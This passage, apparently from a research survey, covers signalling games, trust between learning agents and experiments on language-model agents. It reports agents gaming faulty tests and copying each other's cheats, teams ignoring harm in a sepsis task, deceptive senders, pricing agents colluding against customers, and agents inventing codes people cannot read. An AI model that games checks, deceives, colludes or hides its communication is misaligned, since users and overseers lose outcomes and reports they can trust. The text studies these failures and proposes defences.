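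Learned trust then has to beat both equal-weight teaching and shuffled trust. Suppose the success rate is 80 per cent with equal-weight teaching, 79 per cent with shuffled trust, 86 per cent with learned trust and 90 per cent with the known-best teacher. Learned trust would have gained six of the ten percentage points available from choosing teachers better. The evidence that trust helped would be stronger if its advantage grew with the number of bad teachers and also appeared in tests with strangers.

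If learned trust does no better than equal-weight teaching, any gain over agents without teachers comes from the teaching. If it beats equal-weight teaching but not shuffled trust, the gain probably comes from following a few teachers closely, whoever they are. If trust improves speed or reward but not success with strangers, it would still be useful in a closed group, but the result would not show that trust had produced a more widely shared protocol.

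Before the experiment, the builder should decide on the smallest improvement that would justify the extra work of keeping trust scores, such as two percentage points, because a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. If the confidence interval lies entirely below that minimum, the result counts against using trust in that system. If the interval includes both zero and improvements larger than the minimum, the experiment needs more runs. Learned trust also has to beat the repaired individual learners by the same margin, since they need no teachers.

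## Communication when the agents' interests differ

In Lewis's signalling game, both players earn the same reward, so a sender that misleads its partner also hurts itself. In many other systems the agents' rewards differ. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both gain from a deal but disagree about the price. Whether a communication channel helps such agents depends on how much their interests overlap, and a designer can often estimate that overlap before training.

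### How bias limits a message

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something that the receiver needs to know but who prefers a different response. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be verified. In the simplest version, the state *t* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The sender sees it and sends a message, the receiver chooses a number *y*, and the payoffs are

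receiver: −(*y* − *t*)²

sender: −(*y* − *t* − *b*)²

The receiver does best when its response matches the state, while the sender prefers a response higher by *b*, the bias. For example, a robot that tells a scheduler how much charging time it needs might prefer to get slightly more.

Exact honesty cannot last. If *b* is 0.1 and the scheduler believes every report, a robot that needs 0.4 does best to report 0.5. The scheduler then learns to subtract 0.1, and the robot learns to add more. Vague messages can survive, however. Sobel and Crawford showed that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.)

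Suppose there are two messages, "low" for states below a cut *c* and "high" for states above it. The receiver answers with the midpoint of the interval, which is *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". A sender exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the messages, so the response it prefers, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between those two answers:

*c* + *b* = *c*/2 + ¼, which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*

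With *b* = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3 and the receiver answers with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both answers, so it is indifferent between them. With *b* = 0.25, the cut falls to 0, so no values count as "low" and the message carries no information.

With more messages, the same condition makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. *N* intervals therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. For *b* = 0.1 and three intervals, this value is 1.2, so the receiver can usefully tell apart at most two messages.

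| Bias | Most messages | Share of the receiver's squared error that they remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

The temptation to exaggerate hurts the sender itself. At a bias of 0.1, the sender's average loss is 0.093 with no information and 0.041 with two messages. If the sender could commit to complete honesty, its loss would be only 0.01, and the receiver would gain too.

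### Measuring common interest

A single bias describes conflicts over amounts, but many tasks involve a choice between separate acts. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, measured agreement in such games by comparing how the two players rank each pair of acts in each state. With three states and three acts, there are nine comparisons, three in each state. Their measure, *C*, is 1 if the players agree on every comparison and 0 if their rankings are reversed in every state.

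They generated 1,500 games with random payoffs for each level of *C* and searched for equilibria in which the receiver's acts depended on the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with *C*. Surprisingly, a few games had one even when *C* was 0. Here is an example that they constructed, with the sender's payoff first in each cell:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
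| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

The sender can use signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 3, and either signal with equal probability in state 2. The receiver answers signal 1 with act 1, and signal 2 with act 2 two-thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise. After signal 1, act 3 would earn the receiver 6 if the state is 1 but nothing if the state is 2, which happens one time in three. Act 1 therefore gives the receiver a higher average payoff (4.67 against 4), so the signal's ambiguity protects the sender from act 3. The receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, compared with 1.58 in a perfect signalling system.

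This information does not benefit either player, though. The sender averages 3 and the receiver 3⅓, the same as they would get if the receiver ignored the channel and always chose act 1. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez also point out that the receiver could stop using the signals here without lowering its payoff. Some of the other cases they found are less fragile, and one still qualifies under a stricter definition of conflict. They do not claim that informative signalling is possible in constant-sum games, where one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

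Their second measure concerns how much a player's ranking of the acts changes from state to state. If one act is best for the receiver in every state, the receiver needs no information, however closely the two players' interests align. This is the case in about a ninth of the games where *C* is 1, so the share of those games with useful signals stays below 100 per cent.

### Checking a task before training

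These results suggest a check that needs only a table of both agents' payoffs.

1. Find the receiver's best act in each state. If it is always the same, a channel has nothing to contribute.
2. For each state, ask whether the sender would rather have the act that the receiver would choose in some other state. If it never would, an honest protocol is stable.
3. If the sender would sometimes misreport, merge the states that it would confuse, work out the receiver's best act for each merged group, and ask again.
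4. Compare both agents' rewards under the resulting protocol with their rewards without a channel.

When the conflict of interest is small, truthful reporting may still pass the second step. If states are 0.05 apart and the sender's bias is 0.02, a true report leads to an outcome 0.02 from the one the sender prefers, while reporting the next state up leads to one 0.03 away. Even when an equilibrium passes, agents may fail to find it, as they often do when their interests are identical.

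### Early experiments with learning agents

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two neural agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own values for the items, hidden from the other. They took turns proposing splits until one of them accepted or time ran out, in which case both got nothing. Selfish agents earned only the value of their own share, while prosocial agents earned the combined value of both shares. In some versions the agents could see each other's proposals, which became binding if accepted. In others they exchanged strings of arbitrary symbols, which were non-binding "cheap talk".

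The table gives the pair's combined reward as a fraction of the best possible, averaged over 20 training runs:

| Channel | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cheap talk | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Cheap talk and visible proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The selfish agents mostly repeated one symbol, whatever items were in the pool. In the prosocial pairs, one agent reported its values and the other worked out the split. A classifier trained on the messages could recover the reporting agent's value for an item 81 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a selfish agent in the same position and 20 per cent by chance. Both kinds of agent had the same networks and channel, so the difference must come from their rewards.

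Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge, but they had tested paired agents only at the two extremes. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) tested the range between them by varying how far the interests of a sender and a receiver overlapped. The agents communicated more when they had more in common, and standard learning algorithms could produce communication even when the agents were partly in competition. With a slight change to the negotiation game, competing agents learned to communicate in that game as well, provided that both benefited.

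Simulated evolution produces similar results and shows how a vocabulary shrinks. In *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, Krieger (2023) started populations of speakers and listeners with a perfect code of three words for states of low, medium and high intensity. The speakers wanted stronger responses than the listeners wanted to give. When the conflict was slight, three words usually survived, but a moderate conflict left two and a severe one left a single word that carried no information. Speakers began to use the word for an intense state in milder ones, and listeners learned to discount it. Krieger compares this to the way English speakers weaken intensifiers such as "very" and "so" by overusing them.

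### Senders that never settle

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) found that exaggeration and discounting can keep a channel informative, though they seem bound to ruin it in the charging example. Their sender, a Q-learner, played a discrete version of Crawford and Sobel's game with 21 evenly spaced states. The receiver always knew the sender's current policy and gave the best response to it.

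Without bias, meaning that the agents' goals were identical, all 1,000 runs that started from meaningless messages captured at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from information. Runs that started from complete honesty also ended slightly below 100 per cent. The sender occasionally tried random messages, which drew the receiver's responses towards the middle. The sender then learned to exaggerate slightly to compensate, and ended up sending the same message for some different states near 0 and 1.

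With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the sender's policy never settled. Calvano and colleagues prove that none of the game's equilibria is stable for this learner once the bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states, or 0.025 in this game. In the simulations, the sender used the same message for all the highest states. It distinguished the lower states almost perfectly, but the meanings of its messages kept changing. In a given state, the sender would start using the message for a higher one, the receiver would adjust, and the sender would switch messages again. On average, both players did better than in the best equilibrium.

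This works because the receiver discounts each exaggeration as soon as it appears. A human user or a second learning agent will be slower. Calvano and colleagues found similar results with a receiver that learned faster than the sender, but they suspect that messages could lose their meaning with a slower receiver. They also cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both players learned and still exchanged substantial information. It seems safest to design receivers that adapt quickly, which also helps when interests are shared.

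The right amount of exploration also depends on the bias. A sender whose random choices faded very slowly nearly always became completely honest when there was no bias, but slow fading eventually lowered its payoff when there was one. A designer who isn't sure that the agents' goals match may therefore prefer to let exploration fade sooner.

### When silence is the right answer

Biologists often use the Sir Philip Sidney game to study honest begging. A donor has water, and a beneficiary knows whether it is thirsty. If the donor gives the water away, the donor's chance of survival falls from 1 to *U*. The beneficiary is certain to survive if it gets the water. Without it, its chance of survival is 0 if it is thirsty and *V* if it isn't. The two are related, so each player's reward is its own survival plus *r* times the other's. Signalling lowers the beneficiary's survival, so this is not cheap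 talk.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, trained pairs of Q-learners on this game for 500 rounds and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The beneficiary could stay silent or send a signal costing 0.25 or 0.75. At the best learning settings they found, the results were:

| *r*, *V*, *U* | Beneficiary never signals | Donor's most common policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 83.3% of runs | Always keep, 97.1% |
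| 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 | 46.1% | Always give, 94.6% |
| 0.9, 0.75, 0.95 | 82.4% | Always give, 48.2% |

They conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling. Their evidence doesn't support such a broad claim, because the donor had no use for a signal in any of these settings. The donor does better to keep the water in the first row even if the beneficiary is thirsty (1 against 0.7), and to give it away in the other two even if the beneficiary isn't thirsty. The reported runs also kept the beneficiary either always thirsty or never thirsty, so it had no changing state to report.

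Their theoretical argument compares signalling with silence while the donor's act stays the same, but a signal can only benefit the beneficiary by changing that act. If *U* and *V* are both 0.5 and *r* is 0.75, the donor should give water only to a thirsty partner. Water would still raise the reward of a beneficiary that isn't thirsty from 1.25 to 1.375, so it would lie if signalling had no cost. With a signal cost of 0.25, lying would instead lower its reward to 1.125. A thirsty beneficiary would still signal, because doing so would raise its reward from 0.75 to 1.125. Honest signalling is therefore an equilibrium at this cost. The experiment included the same cost, but not these values of *U*, *V* and *r*.

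The experiment shows that learners can drop a costly signal that serves no purpose, but also that this learning can be noisy. In the second row, the donor nearly always gave, yet fewer than half of the beneficiaries learned that they didn't need to signal.

### A signal that divides the work

A true message may help even when the agents compete for the same reward. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, modelled two foragers on a line. Both start at a reward of 1 and don't know about a larger one at the far end. If they are at the same reward, they split it. To increase its own total reward, each forager chooses a fixed exploration rate, which is the probability that it moves at random instead of towards the best reward it has found.

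In one version, a forager that reaches the far reward automatically informs the other, which can then switch to a second exploration rate. The table gives the pair's combined reward when the far reward is 2.1 and lies four steps away:

| Signal | What the foragers do | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| No | Both stay | 5,000 |
| No | Both explore | 9,357 |
| No | One explores and the other stays | 11,082 |
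| Yes | Both explore until one succeeds, then the other stays at the small reward | 11,362 |

Without the signal, 83 per cent of starting points led both foragers to explore when they adjusted their rates in small steps. Neither could gain by changing alone, although both would have been better off if one had stayed behind. With the signal, both exploring was no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium left was the one in the last row, which was better than every outcome available without signalling.

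Across many distances and reward sizes, the signal raised the combined reward in the worst equilibrium by up to 20.9 per cent. The gain was usually smaller than in the example above, which is close to that maximum. Among the poor equilibria in which both foragers explored, the signal removed 45 to 100 per cent of those where an alternative would benefit both, depending on how far ahead the foragers looked. It removed only 8 to 29 per cent of those where one forager would have to lose for the pair to gain. It removed none of the poor equilibria in which both stayed put, because neither forager found anything to report. Even in the example, two foragers that both stayed put and made only small adjustments would continue to stay put.

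Wolfe and Plotkin built a truthful signal into the model, so their foragers did not have to invent a protocol and could not lie. A forager that could choose its messages might announce a discovery before making it, to keep its rival at home. The result is a good reason to provide a reliable "found it" signal if the designer can tie it to a sensor or a log, but it gives less reason to expect competing agents to develop one themselves.

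### Three failures that look alike

Poor results in a system with mixed interests can have different causes. The clearest way to tell them apart is to compare each agent's reward, and the outcome for the people it serves, with and without a communication channel.

| Failure | Who loses | Effect of a better shared protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination despite shared goals | All the agents, compared with what they could achieve | Cures it |
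| Deception from opposed goals | The receiver, while the sender gains | Can make it worse |
| Agents cooperating against the people they serve | Those people, while the agents gain | Can make it worse |

Most problems among agents with a common reward are coordination failures, such as opposite codes, pooled states and channels that no agent starts to use. Fixing them would benefit every agent, so the methods for improving learners and sharing codes apply directly.

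A sender can't reliably mislead a receiver that interprets its messages at random. Repairing communication by teaching the receiver the sender's code may therefore also give the sender its first chance to exploit the receiver. Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish such manipulation from communication for this reason. A measure of influence would be high in both cases, because the receiver's actions depend on the messages.

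A receiver that keeps learning can always go back to ignoring the channel, so deception tends to last only while the receiver is still adapting, or while enough messages are true to make listening worthwhile. Communication may then stop, and the logs will look the same as those from the joint exploration problem. A designer can distinguish the two by retraining copies of the agents with a shared reward. If the copies start to communicate, as Cao and colleagues' prosocial agents did, conflict was the likely cause. The designer then needs to change the incentives, for example by making offers binding, checking claims or giving the agents a larger share of each other's reward. Extra rewards for signalling and listening would be the wrong fix, because the agents have good reasons to stay silent.

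The third failure can look like a success when judged by the agents' own rewards. Suppose two companies use agents to set prices, and the agents learn to keep prices high together. Both companies earn more at their customers' expense, and the agents' messages, if they have any, may be perfectly clear to each other. Calvano and colleagues refer to research in which pricing algorithms earned more than competition should allow, which amounts to collusion between the firms. A better protocol could make such cooperation easier to start and maintain, and people may find a private protocol hard to read. The designer has to measure the outcome for customers directly, because no test of communication between the agents would reveal the harm.

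Fixing one failure can encourage another. Giving agents a share of each other's reward removes their motive to deceive each other, which helps in a fleet with one owner. If the agents represent a buyer and a seller, however, sharing rewards may lead them to favour each other over their clients.

### What trust can add

A learner that chooses its teachers by results gains some protection from incompetent ones. Teachers that profit from misleading others are harder to guard against because they can adapt to the trust rule.

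When agents' interests differ, TSLEC's rule fails at the first step, because a successful lie can raise the teacher's reward above the learner's recent average. The liar would then gain trust because its victims were doing badly. A rule based on how the learner does after following the advice would at least count the harm against the teacher.

Even with the right evidence, reputation keeps messages honest only if the learner can later find out whether a message was true, the teacher expects to meet that learner again or to meet others who know its record, and the teacher gains more from being believed in future than from lying now. Cao and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that their selfish agents failed to use cheap talk partly because the agents had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a lie. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite other work with learning agents in which reputation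 made it worthwhile to give up a short-term gain.

The speed of the trust rule matters too. Suppose a truthful message earns the teacher 1 per round as long as the learner listens, and a lie earns 3. After each round, the two meet again with probability δ. If the learner stops listening for good after one lie, honesty earns 1/(1 − δ) in total and lying earns 3. Honesty pays if δ is above ⅔, or when the teacher expects more than three rounds. If the learner needs six bad outcomes before it stops, as with a fully trusted teacher under TSLEC's steps, a teacher that always lies earns

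3 × (1 − δ⁶)/(1 − δ)

Honesty is now the better strategy only if δ is above about 0.935, which means the relationship is expected to last more than 15 rounds. Losing trust slowly protects honest teachers from bad luck, but it also lets dishonest teachers keep that trust for longer.

A teacher can do better still by mixing lies with useful advice. Under TSLEC's steps, it could lie in more than half of all episodes without losing trust on average. Raising the penalty would reduce how often it could lie safely, but learners would also drop honest teachers by mistake more often.

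Neither change helps much when the stakes vary. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that a lifetime of honesty is worth 10 to the teacher, and that it can gain 20 from a single lie. It will lie, even if it has been truthful in a hundred smaller matters and the learner would detect the lie at once. The same problem arises in any round the teacher knows is the last. The learner's high trust score accurately reflects the teacher's past honesty but doesn't help the learner decide whether to believe it in these cases. A designer can limit the damage by requiring an independent check whenever the learner could lose more by acting on a message than the teacher would lose by being caught lying. Newcomers should also start with little trust, or an exposed liar could return under a new name.

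Being able to identify its partners can even help an agent exploit them. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent with a community of ten, half of them prosocial, and then tested it against the prosocial ones. When it made the first proposal and the agents could see only each other's proposals, it obtained 82 per cent of the value available to it. With name tags that identified its partners, it obtained practically all of that value, because it could recognise those that would give way. Public trust scores might have the same effect by showing a dishonest agent which peers are the most generous.

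Reputation also supports agreements that the designer doesn't want. Two pricing agents that remember each other's behaviour can punish a price cut as easily as a lie. If their trust scores depend only on their own rewards, each will trust the other more for keeping prices high. Customer ratings, or a record of the prices customers paid, would provide evidence missing from the agents' rewards.

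## What spreads when language-model agents learn from each other

Two language models can explain a signal to each other in English, and each already expects messages to mean something. They therefore largely avoid the joint exploration problem, in which agents have to wait for a lucky first success. But they still have to settle on one of several equally good conventions, and they still copy what seems to have worked for their peers.

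Copying can also happen much faster than it does among urn learners, which change their habits one ball at a time. Language-model agents mostly learn from the text in their prompt, such as a record of earlier rounds or a teammate's code, and a single example there can change what they do next.

### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of language models can reach a convention that nobody imposes. At each step they drew two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt contained an agent's last five rounds but did not mention a group, so nothing in it indicated that the agent's partner changed between rounds.

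With each of the four models, groups of agents came to agree on one letter. For three of the models, this took no more than about 30 meetings per agent, and larger groups, of up to 200 agents, agreed at a similar speed. This problem is easier than Lewis's game because the agents only have to match each other. They have no hidden state to report, so partial pooling can't occur.

Any letter would have worked equally well, but some won far more often than others. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents with an empty memory chose each about half the time, yet most groups settled on M:

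| Model | Agents choosing M with no memory | Groups settling on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Claude's 26 groups out of 40 could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the other results are too lopsided for that. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to how agents reacted to failure. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each agent therefore had the bias from the start. Testing an agent with an empty memory couldn't reveal it, but testing a single agent with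 different histories could have.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how four models responded to every possible memory, then used the results to simulate groups of many sizes choosing between two words. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference and sometimes reversed it. For example, a lone Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a small pilot may not predict what a large deployment will do. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a similar trend for opinions. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed the same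 or rose slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to matter less.

The last two columns of the table come from a test of how stable a convention is. After a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always used the other letter. One committed agent among 48 was enough to move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 groups kept M until two thirds of the agents were committed to the other letter. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent. The comparison between models is rough because the Llama 3 figures come from only three runs per test, using agents with a shorter memory.

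Trust scores might help a group resist such a minority. The agents in this experiment gave every partner's choice the same weight. A committed agent fails in most of its meetings until the group adopts its choice, so even a score based on reward would reduce its influence.

### Inventing a code

Language models communicate in English unless something prevents it. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) prevented it by requiring every message to be twelve symbols from a two-symbol alphabet. The sender, GLM-5, saw one of 4,096 objects, each a string of four letters, and the receiver, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to pick it out of eight candidates. Both were then told only whether the choice was right. Their weights stayed fixed, but another model, Claude Opus 4.8, periodically rewrote each agent's instructions after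 reading that agent's own rounds.

This produced the clearest success in a signalling game between language models. The pair identified 90.6 per cent of new objects, compared with 33.3 per cent under the original instructions. A receiver that knew no code but noticed repeated patterns in the messages would have reached 58.9 per cent.

The old problems returned in a harder game with 216 objects and 256 possible messages. The messages had no room to encode each letter separately, so the sender had to treat the whole object as a number. The pair succeeded only 11.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. In the sender's code, 124 of the 216 objects shared a message with another object. The receiver could remember 19 rounds, which included just over one success on average. It would usually have needed about three successes to work out the code, even if it had known what kind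 of code to look for. When the experimenters gave the receiver the sender's rule, its success rate rose to 96.8 per cent.

Anand and colleagues then penalised the sender for reusing messages, kept successes in the receiver's memory for longer, and let the sender settle on a code before the receiver's instructions changed. The penalty has the same purpose as the bias against ambiguity that Spike and colleagues found necessary in simpler agents. With these changes, one run in ten reached a high success rate (87.8 per cent). When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the instructions instead, all four runs did about as well, but they started with a sender that already had a good code, which only four of seven attempts had produced.

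Shared knowledge probably helped too. The successful codes used binary numbers, which any model trained on human text has learned, and the same model rewrote both agents' instructions. Lewis's idea that one convention might stand out is more plausible for these agents than for two urn learners.

Agents can also abandon English because it takes too long. In *GlossoGen*, an observer sees the symptoms of a fictional alien, and a specialist knows the treatments. Every character they send uses up time. Teams of strong models invented short codes when they had a budget of 150 characters and could discuss their methods between rounds. One GPT-5.4 team used "@L12gA" to mean "sound a gentle tone at all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left." The agents could often interpret new combinations of familiar parts, so they had learned more than a list of phrases. Most attempts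 on this small budget still failed, and teams that couldn't discuss their methods rarely succeeded.

Separate teams developed different codes even when they used the same model, so their members would probably fail a new-partner test. But newcomers could ask what a symbol meant, which urn learners can't do. Llama 3.3, which never developed a code of its own, partly learned one from examples of Sonnet 4.6 agents using it. A few strong agents could therefore teach weaker ones a code that people can't read, even though nobody had rewarded the agents for hiding anything.

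### How cheating spreads

Agents can pick up a way of cheating just as easily. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. They were told not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

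Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. Four fifths of that total came from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Part of that gap may come from the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too. A later experiment avoided this by planting cheats in the record, and one accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 per cent.

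The 44 per cent cheating rate is high for agents that had seen no cheating. The likely cause is a sentence in their instructions stating that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they did not.

Catching a cheat did not stop others from copying it. These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

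| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection, possibly because agents could still learn from it how to pass the test. Warnings worked much better when they came before the system had accepted the cheat.

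Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. On the other, which accounted for a third of all submissions, no agents cheated. Two problems are too few to show how often cheating would spread in practice.

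The habit carried over to new work. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove much of the habit, as long as the cheat isn't also in the new agent's record.

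Some models resisted, including Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that the ranking of models changes with the setting. They trained small models with a grading program that was easy to fool, then showed the resulting code to other models as examples. After ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 produced working cheats in 85 per cent of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 per cent. GPT-5.5 was less resistant when it could retry, and cheated in about 15 to 25 per cent of the cases where its first attempt had failed.

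### Problems that no agent takes on

A team can also behave worse than its members would alone, even if none of them has copied a bad habit. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep costs below a set limit, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders.

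Teams of Mythos Preview agents built programs that caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. Missing cases also saved money, so the teams had in effect chosen a different balance between catching cases and keeping costs down. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, so results from one task don't predict how a team will do on another.

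Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and when they noticed harm they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for whether agents had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels. The explanation was also weaker for the news task.

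A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a document setting out the safety requirements with a safety lead, who was a coder responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. This combination closed most of the gap on both tasks, except for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

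Trust scores for individual agents could miss this failure, because every coder might do its own part well and earn a high score while nobody checks whether the parts are safe together.

### When trust rewards cheating

A trust score that rises with a peer's reward also rises when the peer gets that reward by cheating. On Vaid's problems, an honest agent always fails the faulty test and a cheating agent passes it. If passing earns the reward, learners will come to trust the cheating agent and lose trust in the one that reported the fault. This is an inference, since neither Vaid nor Hu and colleagues tested a rule like TSLEC's.

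The closest direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Hu and colleagues asked a language model to assign each task to one of four coders. The model could see the coders' earlier code, their costs and how often they had passed the flawed tests. Several models chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same coder, even without information about costs and without cheating themselves.

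Such a preference could turn a fading habit into a spreading one. Hu and colleagues derive the condition for a chain of agents that learn from each other's passing code. Suppose a small share *x* of that code consists of cheats. An agent that sees *k* examples has a chance of about *kx* of seeing a cheat, and copies it with probability θ. If an agent that sees no cheats passes with probability *u*, then

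share of cheats in the next round ≈ *x* × *k*θ/*u*

With five examples, a 4 per cent chance of copying and a 25 per cent chance of passing honestly, the multiplier is 0.8, so cheating dies out. If trust makes agents twice as likely to pick a cheating peer's code as an example, the multiplier doubles to 1.6 and cheating spreads. With the same trust but an 80 per cent chance of passing honestly, the multiplier is only 0.5, so cheating dies out. Reward-based trust is therefore most likely to spread cheating on hard tasks, where honest successes are rare.

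Lowering a cheating agent's trust score may not stop its cheats from spreading if learners can still see its work, since many of Vaid's agents copied even rejected cheats. It would be safer to use trust scores to decide both what enters the shared record and whose advice agents follow. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread.

### What trust could track instead

One alternative is to base trust on results that someone has checked. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested this with teams of five agents, three of which inserted subtle errors on purpose. After each question, a judge rated the team's answer from −1 to 1, and every agent's credibility changed according to

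new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × agent's contribution × rating)

An agent that contributed heavily to a bad answer therefore lost more credibility than one that the team had ignored. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 65 to 75.5 per cent when these scores were used to combine the answers of Qwen 2.5 agents. The scores also helped in nearly all the other comparisons, although accuracy fell by seven points in one of them. These results are encouraging because the bad agents were in the majority. But the models were small, and the bad agents were not trying to fool the judge. An agent that did fool it would gain credibility for bad answers.

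The check must therefore be harder to manipulate than the original test. Hu and colleagues ran the submitted programs outside the usual testing software and compared the answers directly, which blocked all three kinds of cheating they studied. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent that invents a plausible value can score as well as one that calculates it. Across 174 tasks, far fewer results passed its four checks than the ordinary scores suggested.

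Checking can also make learners distrust honest agents. The separate verifiers that Hu and colleagues tested blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Suppose an agent is right 90 per cent of the time and the verifier wrongly rejects a quarter of its correct work. Its work would pass only 67.5 per cent of the time, so a learner with a trust threshold of 0.7 would stop following it. Most verifiers also let more cheats through when they were told that the code had passed the original tests, so a designer should withhold that information.

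Trust could also be based on performance on held-out tasks, which agents haven't seen before. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this. The designer should also choose the tasks, because an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work (*Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026). None of these experiments compares trust based on held-out tasks with trust based on reward.

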